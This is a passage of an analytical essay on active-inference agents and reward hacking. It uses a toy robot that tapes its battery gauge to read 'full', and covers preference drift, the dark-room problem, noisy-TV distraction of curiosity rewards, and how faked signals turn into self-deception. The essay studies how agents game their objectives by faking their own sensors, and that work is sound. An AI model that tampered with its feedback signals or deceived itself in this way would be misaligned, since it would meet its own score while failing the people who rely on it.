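| Do nothing | 0.20 | 3.76 | 4.02 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because if the gauge is untaped, wanting a full battery with probability 0.99 is equivalent to wanting a full reading with probability only 0.94. But a robot that wants the reading with probability 0.94 also tapes the gauge, since taping has a lower score (0.06) than charging (0.36). The change in behaviour therefore comes from whether the preference is about the battery or the reading.

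The scores also show how strongly the robot favours one action over the other. A robot that picked between charging and taping at random, with weights e^(−G), would tape about two-thirds of the time if it preferred the reading, and still about 4% of the time if it preferred a full battery.

### Why the ambiguity term doesn't help

One might expect an agent that minimises ambiguity to keep its sensors working properly. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) write in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that minimising ambiguity leads an agent to observations that let it recognise what is happening outside it. They compare the agent to a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where it will be clear whether the keys are there.

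A gauge stuck on "full" gives the same reading whatever the state of the battery. Its reading has no noise once the state is given, so its ambiguity is zero, the best possible value. A working gauge with little noise also scores well. Ambiguity goes up when one state can produce many readings, but not when many states produce the same reading, which is what makes the stuck gauge useless.

The term can even favour taping the gauge. For the robot that wants a full battery, taping (3.82) beats doing nothing (4.02), because the battery is equally flat in both cases and the tape removes the gauge's noise. If the charger were so worn that it left the battery full only 12% of the time, charging would score 3.89, and this robot would tape the gauge too. A preference about the world therefore protects the gauge only while the robot has a reasonably effective way to change the world.

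The formula does contain a cost for losing sight of the battery, but it is in a different place. Rearranging the version with preferences over observations gives

G = −Σ q(o|π) ln C(o) − information gain

where the information gain is how much the agent expects the reading to tell it about the external state. For charging, this is 1.07 − 0.34 = 0.73. For taping it is 0.01 − 0 = 0.01. Taping costs the robot 0.34 nats of information and improves the preference part by 1.06 nats, so the preference wins.

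It wins because the preference is strong. Suppose the robot prefers "full" with probability c instead of 0.99. Setting the two scores equal gives

ln( c/(1 − c) ) = 0.34/0.23

so c is about 0.81. With a weaker preference than that, the robot charges, even though its preference is about the reading. A reward maximiser has no counterpart to this, since it always wants more "full" readings. The risk term asks for a match between two distributions, and a robot that prefers "full" 77% of the time gets exactly that from honest charging, while a gauge that always reads "full" overshoots.

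In a grid experiment on navigation and learning, Torresan and colleagues distinguish soft from hard goals by how strongly the agent prefers to reach its target. Soft preferences seem to be an easy defence against tampering, but they make the agent less useful. The robot is safe because its preferences tolerate an unreliable battery, so an owner who wants the battery full 99% of the time can't use it.

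### When the robot would leave the gauge alone

The robot uses the tape because its preference is about the reading, its model includes what the tape does, and taping takes little effort. If any one of these were not true, the robot might not use the tape.

The second condition is easy to overlook because the standard model omits it. In the version that Torresan and colleagues and most others use, a reading depends only on the external state. Actions can change that state but cannot directly affect the sensor. If the robot's model contains only the battery, and the robot believes that taping does nothing to the battery, it predicts "full" with probability 0.14 after taping, the same as after doing nothing. The plan scores 3.76 and the robot ignores it. To predict that taping would produce a "full" reading, the robot needs a model whose state includes both the battery and the tape. Simulations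 whose models lack a part for the sensor's condition therefore provide little evidence about whether active-inference agents tamper, because the modeller has given the agents no way to represent tampering.

This kind of ignorance is dangerous for the robot that prefers a full battery. Suppose it accidentally tapes the gauge several times and reads "full" each time. Its model can't represent the tape, so it can only conclude that taping fills the battery. It then predicts a full battery with near certainty, which gives a risk of 0.01 and the usual ambiguity of 0.20. Taping now scores 0.21 against 0.63 for charging, so the robot wrecks its gauge while believing that it is looking after its battery, even though it has the better kind of preference. How well a preference over states works depends on how accurately the model represents the way those states produce readings.

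If effort counts against a plan, for example as an unpleasant strain in the motors, the robot that prefers the reading stops taping once that penalty exceeds 0.72 nats. If it can't tell whether the tape has held, it tapes only if the tape has at least about an 82% chance of holding, compared with 73% for the reward-maximising robot. A tape that sometimes fails makes the readings noisy, so here the ambiguity term does count against tampering.

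If the tape is in a storeroom one period away, the robot loses about 3 nats by giving up a period of charging to fetch it, then recovers 0.72 nats in each later period of taping. The trip is worthwhile only if the robot plans at least six periods ahead.

In the podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, host Daniel Filan and Kulveit, a researcher who has compared language models with active-inference agents, discussed whether tampering takes little effort in practice. Filan imagined someone who predicts that they will soon see their hand holding a cup. In front of them are a cup and a picture of their hand holding it. Looking at the picture would seem to reduce the prediction error as much as picking up the cup would.

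Kulveit answered that a static picture probably wouldn't fit a person's model of the world. He mentioned the rubber-hand experiments, in which people watch a rubber hand being touched while their own hidden hand is touched in the same way, and begin to treat the rubber hand as theirs. So a fake can work if it is consistent across several senses. In his view such fakes are rare in ordinary life, and if they were easy to make, people might fall into "wireheading traps" more often. On this account, tampering is difficult, but nothing in the agent's objective rules out looking at the picture.

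### Changing the model

Free energy is measured relative to a model, so an agent could also lower it by changing the model. In the robot's model, the battery has a 10% chance of being full, and the reading "full" has a surprisal of 1.97. If the robot changes the 10% to 90%, the same reading has a probability of 0.86 and a surprisal of 0.15, even though the battery's charge hasn't changed.

Honest learning also changes the model, so changing the model can't in itself be the problem. In the full formula that Torresan and colleagues give for a learning agent, the agent also infers the model's unknown parameters, and its free energy includes a penalty for moving its beliefs about them away from where they started. Suppose the robot began by giving the 90% figure a 5% chance of being correct and the 10% figure a 95% chance. If it becomes certain of the 90% figure after one reading, the penalty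 is −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. Its free energy is then 3.15 nats, while the surprisal of the reading, averaged over both hypotheses, is 1.74, so the bound holds again and the robot gains nothing from the shortcut.

An agent would have to get around this accounting, for instance by rewriting its starting assumptions so that the new figure appears to have been there all along. Even then, the gain is usually short-lived. With an uncharged battery and an untampered gauge, 86% of readings will be "not full", which is improbable under the rewritten model. Its average surprisal is 1.71 per reading, against 0.40 for the old model. Later readings therefore raise the surprisal of a convenient model, provided the gauge is untampered. If the robot has also taped the gauge, every reading agrees with the new model, so the two kinds of cheating reinforce each other and a faked signal can lead to a biased belief.

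### Letting the preference drift

Modellers let most of the probability distributions in the model change with experience, but they keep the prior preference fixed. Vazquez Nuñez explains in a footnote to *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* that otherwise the agent would gradually come to prefer whatever was likely, even if that didn't help it survive.

This happens fairly quickly for the battery robot. Suppose it stores its preference for readings as a tally of 100, with 99 "full" and 1 "not full", and adds each new reading to the tally. Then the charger breaks, and an accurate gauge reads "full" 14% of the time. After 900 more readings at this rate, the tally is about 225 "full" out of 1,000, so the robot's preferred probability of "full" has fallen from 0.99 to 0.225. The risk of doing nothing has fallen from 3.56 to 0.02.

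If somebody then mends the charger, the robot won't use it, because doing nothing has the lowest score, at 0.22, compared with 0.87 for charging and 1.49 for taping. Drift has removed the robot's motive for both tampering and doing its job, without any action that an overseer could catch. It is hard to call this tampering, since the robot never chose it, but it still counts as reward hacking because the robot does well by its own score while its battery stays flat.

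The size of the starting tally determines how fast the preference changes. If the tally had started with 10,000 readings in the same proportions, the preference would still be at 92% after the same 900. Bruineberg and colleagues similarly describe agents and environments as having more or less inertia. A pliable agent in a rigid environment learns, while a rigid agent in a pliable environment reshapes it to suit itself. They note that free energy can reach a minimum without the agent being maximally adapted to any given environment. In their simulation the target stays fixed, so the agent can't lower its free energy by ceasing to want to reach it.

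Some researchers have deliberately let an agent's preferences change. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why infants reach for things when nobody rewards them. Their simulated agent learns a probability density over its own past sensory experience, called a "self-prior", and uses it as its preference. It plans actions that bring its sensations back to what they have usually been. Kim and colleagues liken this to the way people acquire and use a body schema, a sense of what their body is normally like.

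They first split each observation into two parts. One part has to stay within certain limits for the agent to survive, and its preference is fixed. The other covers sensations such as a pattern of touch on the arm, which can vary without endangering the agent, and only this part gets a self-prior. The score then has three main terms:

- a fixed term for survival,
- a familiarity term for matching past experience,
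- a novelty term for gaining information.

The agent has two versions. The simpler one counts how often it has had each observation and uses the frequencies as its preference, or self-prior, starting from equal probabilities. It already has a perfect model of what its actions do and how states produce observations, so any change in its behaviour must come from the self-prior. The other version handles continuous sensations with deep neural networks and has to learn the rest of its model too.

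In the test, the agent had a sticker on its left arm. It had built up its self-prior without a sticker, so the new sensation didn't match that prior, and the agent reached for the sticker with its right hand. It had no reward for reaching and no instruction about stickers.

The result shows that a preference learned only from the agent's own sensations can produce purposeful behaviour directed at something outside it, but not that such a preference is safe. By the same counting rule, an agent that wore the sticker for long enough should come to treat it as normal and might try to restore it if it fell off. The agent also couldn't numb its arm, which would have brought back the familiar touch reading. Because the density covers several senses together, numbness alone might leave a mismatch in the other senses, much as a picture of a cup doesn't feel like a cup.

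Kim and colleagues deal with drift by confining it to sensations that don't matter for survival. But the agent in the simpler version has only sensations of that kind, so we can't learn from its behaviour how well the division would work if comfort and survival conflicted.

### Fixed preferences and what they assume

The usual reply is that the important preferences don't change, because evolution or a designer has fixed them. The literature calls these "fixed priors". If a person's body temperature falls, for example, the brain can't revise its expectation to match, so the prediction error remains until the person does something to get warm. Kulveit told Filan that without something like fixed priors, an active-inference system would mainly try to make its surroundings more predictable, a tendency behind the dark-room objection.

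He suspects that evolution attached a general prediction system to older control circuits that already regulated the body. DNA doesn't have enough room to specify a career, but it may have enough to specify food, mates and an intact body, and the rest is learned. A person who finds it is cold outside comes to believe they will be wearing a sweater when they go out, and this belief then works as a goal.

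Vazquez Nuñez doubts that well-chosen priors are enough, because people are often unsure what they want, while active inference treats preferences as settled. A commenter on her post replied that only the deepest preferences need to be fixed, such as those about body temperature. On this view, an agent has fixed preferences for the conditions that keep it alive but is flexible about how to achieve them. That seems a fair answer to the point about uncertainty, and it is consistent with Kulveit's sweater example.

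It is a weaker answer to the point about faking. Fixing a preference stops it from drifting, but the robot's 0.99 preference for "full" was fixed throughout the calculation, and the robot still taped the gauge. Kulveit's example also concerns sensory input, the signals a brain receives about temperature, so it belongs with the version of G that favours tampering. If the prior on a signal is fixed, the agent will keep trying to bring the signal back to its set point by any means available in its model.

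The reply also has to assume that the signals the agent has fixed preferences about are hard to fake. In living creatures, natural selection may have made these signals hard to fake by methods their ancestors could use, but it has had no chance to do the same for new methods.

A designer can instead fix the preference on the external state. Da Costa and colleagues (2024) present this as a safety advantage, because the user can write the agent's goals explicitly into its world model. This is simple in a model of one battery and one gauge, because the user knows which variable represents the battery. However, they leave open which representations a highly intelligent agent needs, and point to deep neural networks as a promising direction. In a model learned that way, somebody first has to find the variable that represents the battery. If the gauge has always matched the battery in the agent's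 experience, the model may have only one variable for both.

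## Would such an agent hide in a dark room?

An agent with accurate sensors can still improve its score by choosing what to sense. Suppose the battery robot has no preference for a full battery and only tries to keep the average surprisal of its readings low. That average is 0.40 nats if it does nothing and 0.54 nats if it charges, even if the robot knows exactly how well its charger works. A neglected battery is more predictable than a charged one, so the robot leaves it alone. Its owner would call this reward hacking, even though the robot hasn't tampered with anything.

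Researchers call the same argument about living creatures the dark-room problem. If animals act to minimise surprisal, they should find a dark, quiet place where nothing changes and stay there, but animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton imagines an agent that doesn't interpret its sensations and takes their probabilities from how often they occur. Its best policy is to block out its senses or go to the least stimulating place it can find. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if its only aim were to minimise the weighted sum of its prediction errors.

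### Surprising under which model?

Friston replies that the objection is about the wrong quantity. A dark room minimises H[S], the entropy of the sensations themselves. The free energy principle is about H[S|m], the average surprisal of those sensations under the agent's model m. If f(o) is how often a reading o actually occurs, then

H[S|m] = −Σ f(o) ln p(o|m)

The agent's model includes what the agent expects of its own life, so the agent's preferences matter. The table shows what happens if the robot's model expects the gauge to read "full" 99% of the time.

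| Plan | H[S], in nats | H[S\|m] if m expects "full" 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 3.96 |
| Charge | 0.54 | 1.07 |

The neglected battery still gives less varied readings, but they are now mostly readings the robot doesn't expect, so it charges.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) make the same distinction in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* and call the dark-room problem a misapprehension. Natural selection has given animals prior beliefs that make starvation and dehydration improbable, so a dark room without food is highly surprising for most of them, however predictable its sights and sounds. Some creatures do live in the dark, and Friston gives the example of troglophiles, which are adapted to caves. He says dark-room agents can exist only if some creature can survive indefinitely in dark rooms. He admits that this is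 a tautology and compares it with the one in natural selection, that creatures exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues also argue that minimising surprisal can require variety. They score a plan by the risk term of expected free energy with its sign reversed, and split this score into two parts:

value = entropy of the likely outcomes + average log preference for them

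They remark that people care more about variety when they buy chocolate bars than when they buy cars. Suppose someone likes four chocolate bars equally. Always buying the same one scores −1.39, while choosing among all four at random scores 0. If they give one car a preference of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, always choosing the favourite scores −0.03 and choosing at random scores −2.08. The variety comes from preferences that were already spread out, so an agent with a preference of 0.97 for darkness would get its best score by sitting in the dark.

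### Does the reply explain why anyone leaves?

Thornton accepts that surprisal depends on a model, but he objects that an agent's behaviour then depends entirely on which model it has. He imagines robots that film football matches and minimise surprisal. Each sees the same pink blob in the corner of its image. One judges by the statistics of the image, finds blobs normal and does nothing. Another expects fine texture and wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. A third understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution narrows the choice, because only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark replies that many differently adapted animals live in the same wood, and he doesn't see how one of them could be optimal.

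Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), make a similar objection to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind mainly aims to minimise prediction error. They argue that hunger alone wouldn't drive such a mind out of the room, because hunger is predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says he could lie there with his eyes shut and correctly predict that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. The theory therefore needs a prediction about the agent itself, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms".

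Sun and Firestone suspect that predictions of this kind are either false or trivially true. It isn't obvious that people predict how long they will stay in rooms, and if theorists can add such predictions freely, they can explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stand still. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had a similar difficulty when he explained talking to oneself as "self-reinforcement", and Noam Chomsky replied that an account that fits any behaviour has no explanatory force.

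In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that these predictions are optimistic, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar even in a famine. The agent holds them with high *precision*, meaning it gives them a lot of weight against contrary evidence. Sun and Firestone had asked how "I drink water when I'm thirsty" could be an unrevisable prediction if people can decide to fast. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have more precision than the signals from the body.

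Sun and Firestone's second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describes a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies the right electrolytes and a thermostat keeps the right temperature. The room meets every bodily expectation, yet most people would want to leave. A theorist can add expectations about seeing friends and going on hikes, but these are just the desires everybody already knew people had. Sun and Firestone point out that many predictions are pessimistic. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep watch. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make that person drink more.

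Expected free energy can account for the pessimist because it keeps the agent's forecasts separate from its preferences. The drinker forecasts a hangover from going out unsupervised, prefers not to have one, and so chooses the plan that involves the friends. Klein's hunger works the same way, since the agent forecasts being hungry but prefers not to be.

But separate forecasts and preferences look very much like beliefs and desires, a pair that Van de Cruys and colleagues call "an elusive and degenerate duality". Sun and Firestone are right that the theory hasn't got rid of this duality. Even a sympathetic reader like Lundh (2026), who thinks the dark-room objection misses its target, can have this worry. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, he maintains that prescriptions can't be reduced to descriptions.

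The reply therefore shows that minimising surprisal doesn't commit an agent to dark rooms. Whether it also explains why a particular creature leaves one depends on how we find out what that creature expects. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that once we specify the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is a real test if we can specify the expectations before looking at the behaviour, as we can for body temperature. Bruineberg and colleagues note that the human body works best at about 37°C, which anyone can check with a thermometer, and this predicts that an overheated person will look for shade. It is hard to think of a similar way to measure an expectation of reading poetry, so the theorist has to infer it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

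Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that even a perfect mathematical fit wouldn't show that brains work this way. In the usual version of the theory, only errors travel up through the brain. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates little more than that the prediction was wrong, the brain needs many rounds of guessing, which is too slow when an animal is dangerous. If the signal contains enough detail to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent that detail directly, without making a prediction.

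### Leaving to find something out

The other published reply relies less on particular priors. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent has to learn about its world to keep prediction error low over the long term, even if learning raises the error for a while. The information-gain part of expected free energy rewards this learning. In a simple version of this argument, quoted by Lundh, Friston and others say that the first thing people do in a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty.

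An agent that values information may still stay in the dark if it prefers darkness strongly enough. Suppose it prefers darkness to light by 24 to 1. Each period in the light is then worse than one in the dark by ln 24, or 3.18 nats, while the answer to a yes-or-no question is worth at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The agent would leave for one period only if it expected to learn which of more than 24 equally likely possibilities was true, or if the answer would help it in later periods.

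Information gain also doesn't reliably lead to the behaviour a designer wants. If the battery robot has no preference between readings, it will charge the battery, because it then learns more from the gauge (0.34 nats, against 0.21 for doing nothing). But if it is given a charger that never fails, it knows in advance that charging will fill the battery, so it would learn nothing from the reading and goes back to neglecting the battery.

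Sun and Firestone object that people also do things from which they learn very little, such as replaying a favourite song. A terminally ill patient who takes a long-planned trip has little time left to use what they learn from it. Sun and Firestone also criticise Seth and colleagues for not saying how far ahead the agent looks, which could be a day or a lifetime.

Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. They describe the free energy principle as a framework rather than a hypothesis, and want it judged by the testable models it produces, such as those of eye movements. That standard is reasonable for eye movements, but it does not answer Sun and Firestone's question about which mental phenomena the framework is useful for.

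### The noisy television

Conversely, engineers have often rewarded their agents for surprisal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent predicted a compressed version of the next image and received its prediction error as reward. In principle this reward is the surprisal of what the agent sees, but the experiments used the squared error.

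Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. With one way of compressing the images, the agents scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, although the reward included no penalty for it. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it. The researchers suggest that game designers want players to keep meeting new things, so they build games in which success leads to novelty.

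Burda and colleagues also tested a known thought experiment about how a curiosity reward could go wrong. Agents had to find their way through a maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those that also got the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. The agents were still rewarded for reaching the goal, and curves in the paper are averages of only three runs unless it states otherwise. The experiment therefore shows that the television strongly distracted the agents, but not that an agent would watch it forever.

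In theory, though, the television never stops attracting the agent. Even a perfect model can't predict which random channel will come next, so if the reward is surprisal and four channels are equally likely, every press of the button gives a reward of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The agent isn't tampering either, since the television it sees really does change channels. It has found a part of the world where it can produce its own reward without learning anything.

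*VIME* (2016) describes a different reward, information gain about how the environment works:

I(S′; Θ | ξ, a)

This is how much the agent expects to learn about the environment's unknown parameters Θ from the next state S′, given the history ξ and the action a. Once the agent knows that all four channels are equally likely, it learns nothing about Θ from another press and gets no reward for it.

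An active-inference agent can still get stuck changing channels on the television, because the usual formula rewards information about external states, and the channel can be one of them. Suppose the agent has no preference among the four channels. If its model treats the changing picture as sensor noise, pressing the button and leaving it alone both score 1.39, so the agent has no reason to press. If its model treats the channel as an external state that the agent sees clearly, the agent learns which channel came up after each press. Pressing then scores 0, and lower is better, so the agent keeps pressing. The entropy term in Schwartenbeck and colleagues' formula has the same weakness, because it rewards varied outcomes whether or not the agent learns anything from them.

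### Bonuses for exploring that leave the agent knowing less

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that several popular exploration bonuses can favour the less informative of two options. Its example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between *inspection* and *play*. If it chooses inspection, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays off. If it chooses play, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

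One way to compare what the two choices teach is to ask whether an agent could use the record of one to imitate the record of the other. An agent that inspects can imitate the record of play, because it knows the display's rule and can generate suitable digits and colours with its own random numbers. An agent that plays can't reproduce the answer that inspection gives, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring. In the worst case, the player's guess is wrong at least half the time. Inspection therefore gives the agent strictly more information than play.

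An agent that is rewarded for surprisal nevertheless chooses play. Viteri and colleagues assume a 50% chance that the alarm ever rings, so the first observation gives two bits of reward whichever option the agent chooses. After that, the blank display gives no reward, while the active one gives one bit every time it changes colour. An agent that plays also remains more uncertain about the alarm, so it can expect at least as much reward from listening to it as it would with the blank display. Play therefore has the higher expected reward no matter how patient the agent is.

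Two other kinds of bonus have the same result:

- **Counts.** Some bonuses pay more for rarely seen observations. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists these among the main types in use. In the version that Viteri and colleagues study, every best policy skips inspection if the agent adds up its reward over 64 or more steps.
- **Empowerment.** This bonus measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. It favours play because the buttons control the digits on an active display and do nothing to a blank one.

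Viteri and colleagues built this machine to separate variety from evidence. Their proofs are about the best possible policies and don't show how often trained agents would make the mistake in ordinary environments.

Even rewards for learning can go wrong, depending on how they measure it. One rule that Viteri and colleagues examine rewards an agent for the total distance its beliefs move. Suppose an agent thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to a question. If it learns the answer at once, both probabilities move by 0.5, for a reward of 1. If it first gets a hint that is right 75% of the time and then learns the answer, it can expect a reward of 0.5 for the hint and 0.75 for the answer, or 1.25 in total. The agent gets more reward for learning the same thing slowly, so a large enough difference could make it choose a series of hints over a complete answer.

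Expected information gain doesn't have this flaw if the agent adds it up without discounting, because the hint and the answer together are worth the same 0.69 nats as the answer alone. Viteri and colleagues prove that this total always rewards better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability.

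## How does a faked signal turn into self-deception?

Choosing badly what to observe leaves an agent ignorant. A faked signal can do more harm, because it can make the agent sure of something false, though it doesn't always do so. If the battery robot's gauge has tape on it and reads "full", the robot's beliefs can go three ways:

- **It knows about the tape.** It still gives the battery a 10% chance of being full, so nothing has deceived it.
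- **Its model has no tape in it.** It takes the reading at face value and is misled.
- **It wants the battery to be full, and the wish shifts its belief.** It ends up surer than the reading justifies.

We can tell these cases apart by changing only what the robot wants, while keeping its readings and its model of the gauge the same. The robot that knows about the tape stays at 10%, and the misled robot stays misled. Only the wishful robot is deceiving itself, because its belief depends on what it wants.

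### A model without the tape

Suppose somebody else tapes the gauge at "full", and the robot reads it twice in the same period, so the battery doesn't change between readings. The robot thinks the gauge is right 95% of the time, so each "full" reading multiplies its odds of a full battery by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The robot starts with a 10% probability that the battery is full, or odds of 1 to 9. The first reading raises the odds to 19 to 9, or 68%, and the second raises them to 361 to 9, or 98%.

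The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its model wrongly treats the two readings as independent evidence about the battery, when the tape produced both. A robot that wanted an empty battery would also arrive at 98%, so this is an ordinary error rather than self-deception.

Even a small suspicion that the gauge is stuck on "full" changes what the robot believes in the long run. A robot without that suspicion only grows more certain that its battery is full as the "full" readings continue. If the robot starts with a 1% suspicion, two "full" readings still raise its confidence that the battery is full to 89%. But an honest gauge on a full battery should read "not full" about once in twenty readings, so a long run of only "full" readings suggests that the gauge is stuck. The robot's confidence falls to 49% after 50 "full" readings in a row, and to 15% after 100.

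An agent that knowingly tampers with its signal can later mistake the faked signal for a real one if it keeps no record of what it did. People who set a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late don't make this mistake, because they remember changing the clock. A robot that faked its gauge and then erased the record so that it would believe the gauge again would be deceiving itself, even though each later update followed its model correctly.

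### One distribution for belief and preference

Active inference makes it easy to mistake a preference for a belief because it represents both as probability distributions. Torresan and colleagues say the preference distribution indicates which states or observations are "more likely for the agent", a phrase that can be read as describing either a goal or a forecast.

Suppose a programmer saves effort by giving the robot a single distribution, 99% for a full battery, and uses it as both the robot's preference and its starting belief about the battery. The gauge, which has not been tampered with, reads "not full". The odds that the battery is full fall from 99:1 to 99:19, so the robot still gives a full battery a probability of 84%. If it had started with a separate belief of 10%, the probability would now be 0.6%. Instead, the robot needs a second "not full" reading to get down to 22% and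 a third to reach 1.4%. Until then it sees little need to charge, because the preference that should have made it charge has also raised its belief that the battery is full.

The usual remedy is to keep forecasts and preferences separate. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) does this with one model for predictions and another for preferences. The robot's prediction model then assigns a 10% probability to a full battery, its preference model assigns 99%, and the robot charges because the two differ.

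For some beliefs, though, a single distribution does no harm. The forum essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines actions as beliefs that become more likely when the predictor believes them, such as "I grab that glass of water". It defines goals as beliefs that are probable and depend on the agent's own actions, such as "I will be hydrated". Someone who picks up the glass because they expected to hasn't deceived themselves. The essay notes that its definition doesn't yet cover goals that look unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. It also can't be extended to settled facts, because believing "the battery is full already" can't make it true.

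### Preferring a belief

An agent can also keep its forecasts and preferences apart and still believe what it likes, if some of its preferences are about its own beliefs. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, add such preferences to active inference. Their agent picks the belief q(s) that maximises

utility of the belief + α × Σ q(s) ln p(o|s) − λ × KL[ q(s) || p(s) ]

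The middle term, weighted by α, measures how well the belief explains the observation. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes moving away from the earlier belief p(s). The agent can believe whatever it likes as λ approaches zero, and it can never change its mind if λ is very large.

If the utility is constant and α and λ are both 1, maximising this score is the same as minimising variational free energy, and the best belief is the ordinary Bayesian one. So the wishful belief comes from the added utility, since variational free energy alone would penalise it.

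Let the robot get a utility of u × q(full), so that it likes being confident of a full battery. Its best belief is then

q(s) ∝ p(s) × p(o|s)^(α/λ) × e^(u(s)/λ)

where u(s) is u for a full battery and zero otherwise. The wish multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, exactly as a reading does. The table gives the robot's belief that the battery is full, with α and λ at 1.

| What the gauge has shown | No wish | u = 1 | u = 2.94 |
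|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 23% | 68% |
| "Full" | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| "Not full" | 0.6% | 1.6% | 10% |

A wish of 2.94 multiplies the odds by 19, so it changes the robot's belief as much as one extra "full" reading would. Tape on the gauge and a wish inside the robot can therefore lead to the same false belief, and nobody could tell from the belief alone which one caused it.

Hyland and Albarracin simulated single updates of this kind. Two agents with the same starting belief and the same evidence, but opposite preferences about what to believe, ended up far apart when α and λ were low and close together when both were high. This shows that the formula can produce polarised opinions. It doesn't show that people's opinions polarise for this reason, since Hyland and Albarracin chose the preferences themselves and didn't fit the model to human data. They also leave changes over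 time to future work, where the result could depend heavily on whether the wish enters once or at every update. If it enters only once, readings from a working gauge soon outweigh it. But when the battery is flat, each of those readings lowers the log odds of a full battery by only 2.65 on average, so a wish that raises them by more than that at every update would eventually make the robot certain that the battery is full.

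In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) measured in a laboratory how much such wishes shift people's beliefs. A computer chose one of two carts, which held urns with different mixes of coloured balls, and one of two urns, X or Y. Participants saw the colour of one ball and reported how likely it was that the urn was X. In one block of tasks they earned the same whichever urn it was, and in the other they earned more if it was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X but no new information. This raised their reported belief in X by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

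Participants differed in ways the average does not show. Qiao classified over 60% as Bayesian, meaning that they weighed both carts as explanations of the colour they saw, and their belief rose by 0.5 points. About 17% seemed to pick the single cart that best fitted the colour, and their belief rose by 8.4 points. The battery robot can show why a wish has more influence when an agent picks one explanation. Suppose a full battery is as likely as not, the gauge reads "not full", and the robot considers it equally likely that the gauge is wired correctly or backwards. The chance of a full battery is 5% if the gauge is wired correctly and 95% if it is wired backwards. Both explanations fit the reading equally well, so a robot that averages them stays at 50%. If the robot must choose one, even a slight wish for a full battery can make it choose the backwards gauge and become 95% confident that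 the battery is full.

Behaviour alone may not reveal self-deception. According to *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020), an agent with wishful beliefs acts exactly like an honest Bayesian who has a greater taste for risk. An observer who sees the robot set off on a long trip without charging can't tell whether it overestimates how long its battery will last or accepts the risk of running flat. To call it self-deceived, the observer needs independent evidence of what it believes.

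### Protecting a belief by not looking

An agent can also leave its method of updating alone and control what it sees. Vazquez Nuñez imagines Alice, who wants to be successful but can track only her own sense of success. She doesn't apply to a prestigious university, because a rejection would lower that sense, and applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her. In the first version of the story, in *understanding agency through markov blankets*, the applicant also decides that the prestigious university's courses "aren't that interesting to me anyway". In a later version, she feels guilty and applies to the prestigious university after all.

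Vazquez Nuñez says that applying would lower Alice's perceived success in expectation. That can't be right for an honest belief about a fixed fact. Suppose Alice is 80% confident that she is the successful type, and the university admits half of such people and a tenth of the others. She then has a 42% chance of admission, which would raise her confidence to 95%, and a 58% chance of rejection, which would lower it to 69%. The probability-weighted average is exactly 80%. Someone who updates honestly never expects evidence to raise or lower her belief on average, because if she did, she should have changed it already.

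The story therefore needs another assumption. Alice may mind losing confidence more than she enjoys gaining it. If she cares only about staying above 75%, applying gives her a 58% chance of falling below that and no possible benefit. Or her sense of success may be a tally of achievements rather than an estimate of anything. This would also explain why the safe university appeals to her, since an admission she was certain of would add to the tally without changing what she believes.

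Alice isn't deceiving herself just by avoiding the application. Her 80% was a fair estimate given what she knew, and she has only avoided learning more. But her remark about the courses is self-deception. She has learned nothing new about them, and she would presumably have found them interesting if she had been sure of getting in. Her opinion of them changed because that protects her opinion of herself.

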